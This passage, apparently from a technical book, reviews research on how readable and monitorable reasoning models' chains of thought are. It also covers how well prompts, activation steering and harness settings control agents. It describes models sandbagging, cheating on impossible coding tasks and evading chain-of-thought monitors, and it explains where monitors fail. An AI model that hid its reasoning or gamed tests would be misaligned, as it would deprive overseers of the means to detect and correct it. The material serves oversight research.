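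total effect = p₁ − p₀

minimum share caused by the note = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose the note raises the rate of B from 20% to 80%. The total effect is 60 percentage points, so the note accounts for at least 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, of the B answers. A monitor that flags at least 75% of the B answers gets full credit for its true-positive rate, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.80. This scoring is lenient, because the flagged answers might not be the ones the note caused.

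Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Human experts list the valid routes. If the model reaches the correct answer, it almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to identify which steps it took. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model took none of these routes, because it may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error. These evaluations therefore have no usable negatives and measure only the true-positive rate.

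In an outcome-property evaluation, the result reveals the property. One example is a coding task with a requirement that can't be met without cheating. If all the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect it. Of the three kinds of evaluation, this is the closest to what a supervisor wants from a monitor.

Many of the evaluations involve no misbehaviour. OpenAI includes these neutral tasks partly because better-aligned models misbehave less often in tests, which leaves fewer cases to detect. OpenAI considers it an open question how well results on neutral tasks predict failures in real use.

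### What OpenAI found in 2025

OpenAI concluded that most of the leading reasoning models of the time were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model sides with the user in moral disputes.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final outputs. Tool calls show what an agent did, but many of the properties in the suite concern what influenced the agent, and actions often fit several explanations.

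Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, presumably because they contain more material and leave fewer steps for the agent to do silently. Most reasoning models have a setting, often called reasoning effort, for how much they write before answering, so the supervisor or deployer has some control over the length.

Model size affects how visible a model's reasoning is, because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes and so can do more reasoning in its activations that doesn't appear in the text. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of training compute, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could reach similar results to a large one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor.

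Choosing the smaller model requires more computing, because it reasons at greater length, and sacrifices a little capability. OpenAI calls both of these drawbacks the monitorability tax. The smaller model may also take longer to finish. Many supervisors would probably accept these drawbacks for a task like deleting files from a repository. The finding is tentative, however, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on the kinds of task that the models had trained on, so the loss from switching to a smaller model could be larger on other tasks.

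Larger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Performance improved faster with extra reasoning when the monitor had access to the agent's chain of thought. This matters for a supervisor who trusts only a weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

OpenAI also tried asking the agent follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully. The agent still had its earlier reasoning in context, and the monitor read the new chain of thought that the question produced. This improved monitorability, most for agents that had reasoned little the first time, and asking repeatedly helped further. The agent's answer was less informative than the chain of thought that preceded it. A supervisor who asks an agent what it did would therefore benefit from also reading the reasoning behind the reply, if the provider shows it. OpenAI calls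 these results preliminary, and it had tried only a few question formats.

### Legibility and coverage

OpenAI's approach takes a lot of work because it needs repeated runs, known answers and a monitor for each property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that takes less. A language model grades the chain of thought directly on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. A chain of thought in the wrong language gets a low score for legibility but can get a perfect score for coverage, because it can still contain every step.

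The grader assesses only correct answers to difficult questions. On an easy question, the model may not need its chain of thought, which could be a justification added to an answer it already had. A correct answer to a difficult question shows that the necessary reasoning took place somewhere, so the grader can check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

Before grading five models, Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs reduced coverage, but the legibility of the remaining text often stayed high.

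| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

These scores are close to the ceiling, while OpenAI found its models only fairly monitorable, but the two results are compatible. Coverage measures whether the text contains enough reasoning to support the answer, whereas an intervention evaluation tests whether the text reveals what led the model to that answer. A model that follows an expert's note in choosing option B, and then writes a complete, sensible argument for B, would score 4 out of 4 on both of DeepMind's scales even though a monitor would find no sign of the note's influence.

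Emmons and colleagues present their scores as an early warning, not as a test against a model that is trying to mislead its reader. The scores work well as a warning because a developer who saw legibility drop from 99% to 80% between two versions of a model would know something had gone wrong long before anyone had built a full set of evaluations. But a score of 99% provides little evidence about whether a monitor would catch the agent hiding something.

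### Does training make agents harder to monitor?

Reinforcement learning could raise or lower monitorability. It rewards good answers, so it favours chains of thought that help with the task, and these are often informative. But length limits reward a model for writing less. OpenAI tracked two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little overall. It warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could turn out differently.

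Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied the same question in two much smaller models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and correct format, and tracked g-mean² during training. The table gives the average gains for both models.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
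|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, as OpenAI had found, although the early column probably overstates it a little because it uses the best result in the period. The results depended heavily on the type of training data. Training the larger model on science alone made it clearly harder to monitor on code. Training on instruction following, where the model has to satisfy explicit constraints, worked well even as a final stage, and it raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64.

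Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, and in several domains the two were negatively correlated. When Xiong and colleagues looked for the mechanism, they found that gains in monitorability accompanied more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but the answers did not depend more on the written reasoning. A rising g-mean² can therefore mean that the model mentions the hint more consistently, even if its chain of thought has no more influence on the answer.

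In OpenAI's sandbagging evaluation, which tests whether a monitor can detect a model that underperforms on purpose, the score fell late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then. The apparent decline was a statistical artefact, because the monitor lost marks for failing to detect sandbagging that was no longer happening.

### How many test items survive?

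The artefact arose because the original method kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have a positive effect. Even if an intervention has no effect, about half of the questions will show a small positive effect by chance. Guan and colleagues now split the 30 runs of each version of a question into 18 for selection and 12 for scoring. They keep a question only if the effect in the selection runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and they calculate the score from the scoring runs alone, so that chance results in the selection runs can't inflate it. If fewer than 10% of the questions in an evaluation qualify, they don't report a score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses the same two-stage method to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash.

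The filter is strict. If a hint raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 45% and each version is run 18 times, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The measured effect then has to exceed roughly 29 points to qualify, so this real effect of 25 points would fail more often than it passed.

In 2026, researchers using the released evaluations measured how large this drawback is in practice. They added hints to three sets of questions, ran them on three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and repeated the selection 100 times with resampled runs.

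| Question set | Questions | Average share that qualified | Qualified every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 90 | 19–24% | 7–15 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16–17% | 24–31 |
| MATH (competition-style maths) | 500 | 3–5% | 2–6 |

The MATH results would fall below OpenAI's threshold for reporting. The remaining questions also differ from model to model, because a hint that sways one model may not sway another. Two models with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 on the same evaluation may therefore have been scored on largely different questions. A stronger hint would leave more questions, but not necessarily the same ones for each model.

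The same researchers found a different fault in the impossible coding tasks. To create these, OpenAI's method takes a reference solution and requires a program that is many times shorter or faster, assuming nobody could write one. But people often write reference solutions to be readable rather than short. In one case the reference had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, wrote a valid solution in 93.

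The model passed all the tests in 24 of 250 attempts under a length limit and 24 of 125 under a time limit. With tighter limits and an explicit instruction not to cheat, it passed in 10 of 250 and 14 of 125, respectively. The evaluation counts every pass as cheating, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that these 14 passes under the time limit were all honest solutions. In some borderline cases, the limit was so absurd that the model took it for a typo and relaxed it, with an explanation. On the length-limited tasks, the monitor scored about 17 percentage points higher under the strictest definition of cheating than under the evaluation's own definition.

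These results come from one model on a recreated version of the tasks, and the rate of honest passes probably varies a lot with the model's ability. More capable models should find more of the short solutions, so the labels may get worse over time.

The critique mainly weakens conclusions drawn from small differences between models. It has less effect on OpenAI's comparison of chains of thought with actions alone, because there both monitors judge the same agent. Wrong labels may even understate the advantage of the chain of thought, since a monitor that reads it can correctly see that a solution is honest and still be marked as having missed a violation. The critique does not undermine the definition of monitorability or the score itself, and the critics consider the suite the most comprehensive so far. They argue for more outcome-property tests because they think only these measure the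 detection of harmful behaviour. A model's readiness to mention a hint is at best indirect evidence that harmful behaviour would be detected.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than a year after finding that monitorability was holding up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the results for three views of the record.

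| What the monitor reads | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows when Astra writes more |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Some are empty or nearly empty. At the same medium reasoning effort, Astra writes much less and scores lower on almost every evaluation. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length. This fits the earlier finding about length and suggests that a supervisor could recover some monitorability by choosing a higher reasoning effort.

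Length doesn't explain everything. In one evaluation, the model diagnoses a patient with or without the patient's own opinion in the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought presented what looked like an independent medical argument. Legibility and coverage scores can't detect this. But Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which partly explains the better result for actions and outputs.

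Other differences came from faults in the tests. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some misses occurred because the monitor and the grader disagreed about what counted as a violation, and that part of Astra's advantage on actions came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. So even by OpenAI's own account, small gaps in single evaluations mean little. The overall decline is harder to dismiss because it appears across many evaluations and has a visible cause, the shorter text.

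Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request, for example by writing only in lowercase. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little of this ability and described this as reassuring. Six months later, according to the system card, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of its chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At that length, its predecessor followed them in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

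Another measure is how much a model can do without writing out any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra for the system card, estimated that without a chain of thought, Astra has a 50% success rate on maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the result is even roughly right, a model can now do a much wider range of tasks than before without producing a chain of thought for a monitor to read.

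Neither measurement is a direct measure of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares controllability with six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the instruction and the evaluation. A model that can write in lowercase on request may still mention a hint when nobody has told it not to. The direct evidence comes from Astra, which sometimes avoided detection when instructed to, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning that a hard task requires.

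OpenAI still released the model, arguing that Astra respects safety and security limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its alignment matters more than any monitor. But developers use the chain of thought to judge alignment in the first place, including whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI partly acknowledges this problem and says it won't accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

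The causes are only partly clear. Fortune (2026) described experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI is confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links that rise to reinforcement learning and to training on text written by other models. Better base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI describes controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

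Later measurements have not reversed the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

One result from that autumn also complicates the advice to give monitors as much information as possible. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. It missed 19% of them when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible justification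 in the chain of thought may have misled the monitor, and models from the same family may share blind spots. A supervisor can guard against this by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, then reviewing any session that either flags. On those records the pair would have missed at most 19%, but with more false alarms.

<!-- Note to the editor: the request to confirm use of the Monitoring Monitorability PDF (S7) was still open, so this section does not draw on it. The account of that paper rests on OpenAI's summary (S8), the follow-up post (S12) and the later pages. -->

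## Can instructions bring a model to any behaviour the supervisor wants?

A supervisor who has found a problem in an agent's record still has to correct it, usually by typing an instruction. Whether any instruction would work depends on whether the model's reachable set, here a set of outputs rather than states, includes the desired output from every starting point. The rank test can't settle this for a language model, so researchers have tried to prove what prompts can do, searched for prompts that produce the desired output, and sampled large numbers of conversations. Most of this work concerns small models and simple properties of text, and even there the answer varies with the model, the property and how the conversation began.

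### Prompts as control inputs

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal treatment of this question. The system's state is the context window, which the user and the model take turns adding to, and the user's words are the control input. A model that samples its words with enough randomness can in principle produce any sentence, so the mere possibility of an output is little evidence of control. Soatto and colleagues therefore call a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it almost certainly within a limited number of steps. Meaningful sentences are those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. This excludes gibberish, which makes up nearly all possible sequences of tokens.

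The conditions for controllability are derived for a simplified conversation in which the user and the model each write one token per turn. A necessary condition is that, whatever the latest tokens in the window are, some choice of earlier text leads the model to each possible next token. The sufficient condition is much stronger. With the rest of the window fixed, changing a single token must be enough to produce every possible next token, and no two choices of that token may produce the same one. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition, since swapping "a" for "the" in an old sentence often leaves the next word unchanged. However, a model can fail the sufficient condition and may still be controllable.

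Soatto and colleagues conclude that chatbots are controllable. Their argument assumes, without measurement, that a well-trained model maps inputs to outputs almost one to one if all sentences with the same meaning count as one. They point out that an adversary could also control such a chatbot, and suggest that designers build in safeguards to keep it away from unwanted states.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made the question measurable. They put up to k control tokens in front of a fixed text x₀ and check whether the model's most likely next token becomes a chosen target y. If Rᵏ(x₀) is the set of tokens that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce in this way, a model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and targets when

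Pr(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

So ε is a ceiling on the share of targets that stay out of reach.

The paper also proves a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position combines contributions from all the tokens, so we can split it into a part from the control tokens and a part from the fixed text. If the fixed text's part points partly away from the target, the control tokens have to cancel the stray component, and each of them can contribute only so much. A target is out of reach if, at any position i,

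length of the stray component > k × γᵢ

γᵢ = e^α × σ_v × M_u ÷ gᵢ

M_u is the maximum length of a control token's vector, and σ_v is the most the layer can stretch it. Before normalisation, e^α is an upper bound on the attention one control token can receive, and gᵢ is the total the fixed text receives. For example, if the stray component has length 5 and γᵢ is 0.8, no prompt of six tokens or fewer can work, because 6 × 0.8 is only 4.8. Seven tokens might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't give a limit for a whole model, which stacks dozens of these layers with other components in between.

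For the experiments, Bhargava and colleagues used automated search to look for working prompts on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with fixed texts from Wikipedia.

| Target | Reached with at most 10 control tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | Over 97% on every model |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% on every model |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% on Falcon-7B |

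With k = 10, Falcon-7B's ε is therefore about 0.03 for the first kind of target and 0.54 for the last. Rank mattered surprisingly little among the unlikely tokens that the search reached. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four control tokens or fewer, so almost never seeing an output from a model is poor evidence that the model can't produce it.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Nosrati and colleagues describe the paper's experiments and theory as complementary, with successful prompts bounding the reachable set from below and theory bounding it from above. The two bounds don't yet give a range for the same system, since the upper one applies to one layer and the lower one to complete models. The experiments also differ greatly from a supervisor's situation, because the search could use any string of tokens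 and aimed at a single word, whereas a supervisor writes readable sentences and wants a course of action. The paper leaves longer outputs, chains of thought and models with tools to future work.

### Measuring reach by sampling

A method closer to what a supervisor does comes from Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*. They treat the model as a black box, send it ordinary requests over several turns, and estimate from the replies what such requests can achieve. They call the conversation a dialogue process:

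x_t = φ(x_{t−1}, …, x₀; u_{t−1}, …, u₀)

y_t = h(x_t)

The conversation starts from an opening text x₀. At each turn the user sends an input u, the model φ generates a reply x, and a measuring function h turns the reply into a value y, such as its length or a formality score. The reachable set at turn t contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from x₀.

A model can write only countably many texts, so even a score on a continuous scale can take only countably many values, and there is no point in requiring a score of exactly one third. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error γ and divide the range into bins. Formality runs from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.1 gives ten bins. The bins that the model can reach form the quantized reachable set. A property with categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, has one bin per category and needs no margin.

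They also set a probability threshold p. A bin counts as reachable only if the tester's randomly chosen inputs land in it with probability p or more. The algorithm for one opening then has four steps:

1. Calculate the required number of dialogues, m.
2. Run m separate dialogues of t turns from the same opening, drawing the inputs at random each time.
3. Measure the last reply in each dialogue.
4. Return all the measured values, each widened by γ if the property is continuous.

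The formula for m follows from a short argument. A bin with probability p or more stays empty through all m dialogues with probability at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N bins, the chance that at least one of them wrongly stays empty is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ ÷ N) ÷ log(1 − p)

There must also be at least N dialogues, since each one fills a single bin. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives these numbers:

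| Bins (N) | Threshold (p) | Dialogues needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 104 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 149 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3,688 |

The result requires no knowledge of the model's architecture and holds for any distribution of outputs. When Cheng and colleagues tested the ten-bin case 200 times on Gemma3-4B, the formula's 104 dialogues gave the stated confidence. About 40 would have been enough, so the formula is conservative but not excessively so. One worked example in the paper gives 2,204 samples for eight bins and a threshold of 0.001, but the correct figure from the formula is 5,073.

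Adding bins requires few extra dialogues, whereas lowering the threshold requires many, and the threshold determines which failures the test can miss. Suppose a model gives a disastrous reply in one dialogue out of 1,000. A test with 72 dialogues would miss it 93% of the time (0.999⁷² ≈ 0.93). The tester could then report with 95% confidence that the sample had covered everything reachable, and the report would be correct under the test's definition of "reachable", because an outcome with a probability of 0.001 lies below the threshold of 0.05. A supervisor whose agent ran 10,000 such dialogues would still see about ten disastrous replies.

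All these probabilities also depend on which inputs the tester samples. A random sample of ordinary requests would almost never include the prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found by search, so outputs that only those prompts can produce would count as unreachable. The test therefore gives no assurance against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately. It can also miss an effective instruction that the tester didn't think to include.

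### From one opening to nearly all of them

Being able to reach an outcome from one opening doesn't make a model controllable, because the supervisor may have to correct it in the middle of any conversation. Cheng and colleagues define the α-controllable set as the outcomes that can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of starting states. In their example, a conversation has one of four openings, and the model is asked for a sentence of a given length. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from three of the four openings, they form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

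The second algorithm draws k openings at random, estimates the reachable set for each with the first algorithm, and keeps only the outcomes that appear in every one of them. It needs

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) ÷ log(1 − α)

If fewer than 90% of openings can reach an outcome, the chance that all k drawn openings can reach it is less than 0.9^k. The tester chooses ε, the tolerated weight of outcomes that wrongly pass this check, and δ_C, the tolerated chance of exceeding ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025) ÷ log(0.9) ≈ 56.9, so the tester needs 57 openings.

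However, the overall confidence with those 57 openings is below 95%, because each of the k reachable sets has its own probability of error, δ_R. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. If δ_R were also 0.05, this would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. The paper's software therefore searches for the combination with the fewest dialogues that reaches the desired overall confidence. For ten bins and 95% overall confidence, 62 openings with 201 dialogues each are enough, or about 12,500 dialogues in total. δ_R then has to be about 1 in 3,000.

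The procedure can also leave out outcomes that belong in the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. An outcome that 95% of openings can reach belongs in the set for α = 0.1, yet it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in all 57 reachable sets. In their example, each of the four lengths is unreachable from one opening, so combining all four openings would leave no lengths in the set. Because a few awkward openings are enough to produce a finding that a model isn't controllable, that finding is weaker evidence than a finding that it is.

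### Asking for formality

In the paper's main experiment, the user asks three small models for a story with a formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scores the formality. The openings are unrelated conversation starters. After each reply that misses, the user sends a correction with the requested score, the actual score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. The first request comes with no examples in one version and with five in the other, ranging from "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" (100% formal) to "hey man how's it goin" (0%).

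| Model | Formality, no examples | Formality, five examples | Average word length, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Partly controllable | Partly controllable | 18% of the range |
| Qwen3-4B | Partly controllable | Fully controllable | 7% of the range |
| Gemma3-4B | Partly controllable | Fully controllable | 61% of the range |

All results are for the fifth turn. Without examples, all the models leaned towards formal text, although corrections gradually widened the range of formality they could produce. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples and a single turn did more than five turns of corrections without examples, while for SmolLM3-3B the reverse was true. The last column is for a different task, writing a sentence with a given average word length. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model on formality, was the worst at this, and sometimes produced stock sentences such as the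 one about the quick brown fox. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model that responds well to one kind of instruction will respond well to another.

The corrections often failed to settle the model on the target. Each one gave the model both the requested and the actual score, but the replies tended to overshoot, most visibly from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with five examples. In the two-number system of drift and missing files, the supervisor could calculate the exact correction because its effect was known, but here the same words can have a large effect or none. When asked for 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B produced 12.27%, then 25.24% after one correction. When asked for 96.31%, it stayed between 99.6% and 99.7% through four corrections, and its last reply was identical to its second. This still counts as success in the experiment because the error is within the 10-percentage-point margin.

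Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no examples, the controllable share of the range kept growing up to the largest model. Accuracy improved most among the smaller models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Text of random formality would miss by 0.33, and text with a constant formality of 0.5 would miss by 0.25. The model's scores rose with the requested formality, but its average error was no smaller than if it had always written at 0.5. The paper gives the number of turns as five in one place and one in another, so it is unclear how much help the model had.

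Controllability in this sense is also weaker than steerability, because it requires only that some input produces each outcome, not that asking for an outcome produces it. In a test with image generators, two models covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a pale image was not a reliable way to get one. Cheng and colleagues therefore report accuracy and correlation as well as coverage, and a supervisor needs all three to be good.

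### The distance to an agent with tools

The largest language model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and the properties concern a few lines of text, but the method could also apply to an agent. For the repository agent, a tester could use two bins, one for runs that leave the export script in place and one for runs that don't. The openings would be different repositories at different stages of the task, and the inputs would be different wordings of the instruction to keep whatever a scheduled job might need.

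The most obvious obstacle is the number of runs required. Covering two bins with a threshold of 0.05 takes 72 runs from one starting state, and each run is a complete agent task. For 95% confidence over nearly all starting states and a threshold of 0.001, the formulas give more than 500,000 runs. More detailed descriptions of behaviour require even more runs. Four properties with ten bins each give up to 10,000 combinations. If all of them were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and finding them all from a single starting state would take about 122,000 runs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that precisely estimating complicated reachable sets remains an open problem, and they recommend coarse bins, such as safe and unsafe.

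An agent also changes things outside the conversation, such as files, databases and background processes. To start each run from the same state, the tester must restore them every time. This is feasible in a sandbox but not with live systems or other people. The guarantee also holds only for the inputs, starting states and measurement that the tester chose, so a result for one kind of repository doesn't apply to another.

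No study has yet applied these bounds to an agent with tools. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on more modest questions about an agent's decisions and settings.

### Steering the decision to act or ask

A supervisor with access to the model's weights can also use activation steering. Researchers typically run the model on pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour they want, calculate the difference in activations, and add a multiple of it while the model runs, choosing the multiple to set the strength. This requires no retraining and hardly any extra computation, and the change applies whether or not the prompt mentions the behaviour.

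*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works for agents as well as for text. It includes the decision that mattered in the repository, whether to act or ask. For each request, the agent should call a tool if it has the right one and all the necessary details, ask the user if a required detail is missing, or abstain if no available tool can do the job. The single-turn part has 3,109 requests. After a correct question or refusal, the user supplies the missing detail or tool, and the agent should make the right call. The multi-turn part has 600 longer conversations, 200 for each decision, in which the tools actually run and each result affects what follows.

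The comparison covers eight conditions, including the unmodified model and one that simply has the desired behaviour written into its prompt. The others are steering methods, which mostly differ in how they find the direction to add:

- CAA uses the average difference between positive and negative examples.
- PCA uses the main direction of variation in the activations, and LAT does the same with the differences between paired examples.
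- The linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of example apart.
- SAE steering uses a single feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts.
- ITI changes the outputs of selected attention heads only.

Cai and colleagues used 8,100 pairs of responses, separate from the test, to find the directions for tool use. The table compares the best steering method for each score with the other two conditions.

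| Model and score | Unmodified | Prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first decision | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% (PCA) |
| Qwen3-8B, decision and follow-up | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% (CAA) |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-turn | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% (LAT) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first decision | 25.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% (PCA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decision and follow-up | 2.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% (PCA) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% (linear probe) |
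| Gemma-2-9B, first decision | 38.7% | 65.7% | 46.3% (SAE) |
| Gemma-2-9B, decision and follow-up | 20.5% | 45.3% | 26.5% (LAT) |
| Gemma-2-9B, multi-turn | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% (three methods) |

Plain instructions did better than steering in most of these comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, PCA steering slightly beat the prompt on the first decision, but only 16.3% of its cases also ended in a correct follow-up call, compared with 24.5% for the prompt. Steering an agent to ask a question doesn't ensure that it uses the answer well. Steering did slightly better in the multi-turn conversations, but on Qwen3-8B its 10.5% against the prompt's 9.5% amounts to only six conversations out of 600. The steering result is also inflated because it comes from the best of several methods, chosen after the fact.

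The same models followed instructions about the form of their text far more reliably. When a prompt told them to write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question or end with a set phrase, they complied in 90–96% of cases on average, compared with the 41–66% that prompts achieved on first decisions about tools. The best steering methods, which had to produce the same effects on text without the instruction, managed 28–39%, and none of them ever produced the set phrase. The gap between the two prompting results is some of the clearest evidence that results on text attributes overstate how well instructions control an agent, although the two tasks also differ in difficulty. A model has to detect that a detail is missing before it can ask for that detail, so some of the failures probably reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of control. More capable models would very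 likely score higher.

Steering can also damage abilities that the supervisor wanted to keep. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the linear probe shortened the model's reasoning on maths problems by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. An instruction to be brief shortened it by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. In another test, neither steering nor prompting made the models useful at judging from the record so far whether an agent's next command was safe. Each model's best result was between 48% and 51%, about the same as chance, with answers in an invalid format counted as wrong.

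Steering is also difficult to use for oversight because a direction that makes the agent more likely to ask questions does so whether or not a question is needed. Someone or something still has to decide when to apply it, and a supervisor who could already tell which deletions were doubtful would hardly need the agent to ask.

### Control through settings

The supervisor can also control an agent through its harness. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, 2026) calls this "controllability" and defines it by four properties: the agent's decisions are visible in its logs, explicit settings govern its behaviour, someone else can reproduce a run, and different versions can be compared on the same task. The definition does not cover which behaviours a supervisor can bring about.

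The task is to list the datasets used in up to 50 papers from a machine-learning conference, with at most five records per paper. All versions of the system use the same 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline is a workflow with fixed steps. The second version is an agent that scores its own intermediate results by simple rules, retries when a score is low, and reuses notes from earlier papers. The third also has the language model comment on the results. Zhang and colleagues designed a fourth version that can choose freely among twelve tools, but had not yet evaluated it.

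| Version | Records | Papers covered | Records with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 158 | 42 | 19.0% |
| Agent with rules | 165 | 43 | 16.4% |
| Agent with rules and model comments | 168 | 43 | 18.5% |

The agents found slightly more records, but nobody had compiled a correct list to check them against, so the extra ones may be errors. Each version also ran only once. Switching on the model's comments removed four records and added seven, but two runs with identical settings might have differed by as much, so the results don't show that this setting affects the output.

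The change is clearer in the logs, where the fixed workflow wrote about 7,000 lines and the two agents together wrote about 50,000, including the reasons for retries and for stopping. In one case, an agent found no datasets in a paper on the theory of decision processes. Under its rules, this result scored 0.10 for quality, so the agent searched again with a wider scope until it reached the retry limit. A theoretical paper may well use no datasets. If this one didn't, the first answer was right and the rule caused the wasted work. A supervisor could find this in the log and change the rule.

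In another case, the model correctly commented that the agent had relied on a shortened extract of the paper, and recommended reading the section on experiments. The agent had no tool for retrieving a particular section, so no rewording of the advice could have made the agent follow it, though adding such a tool might have.

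## Does an agent keep to its goal over a long task?

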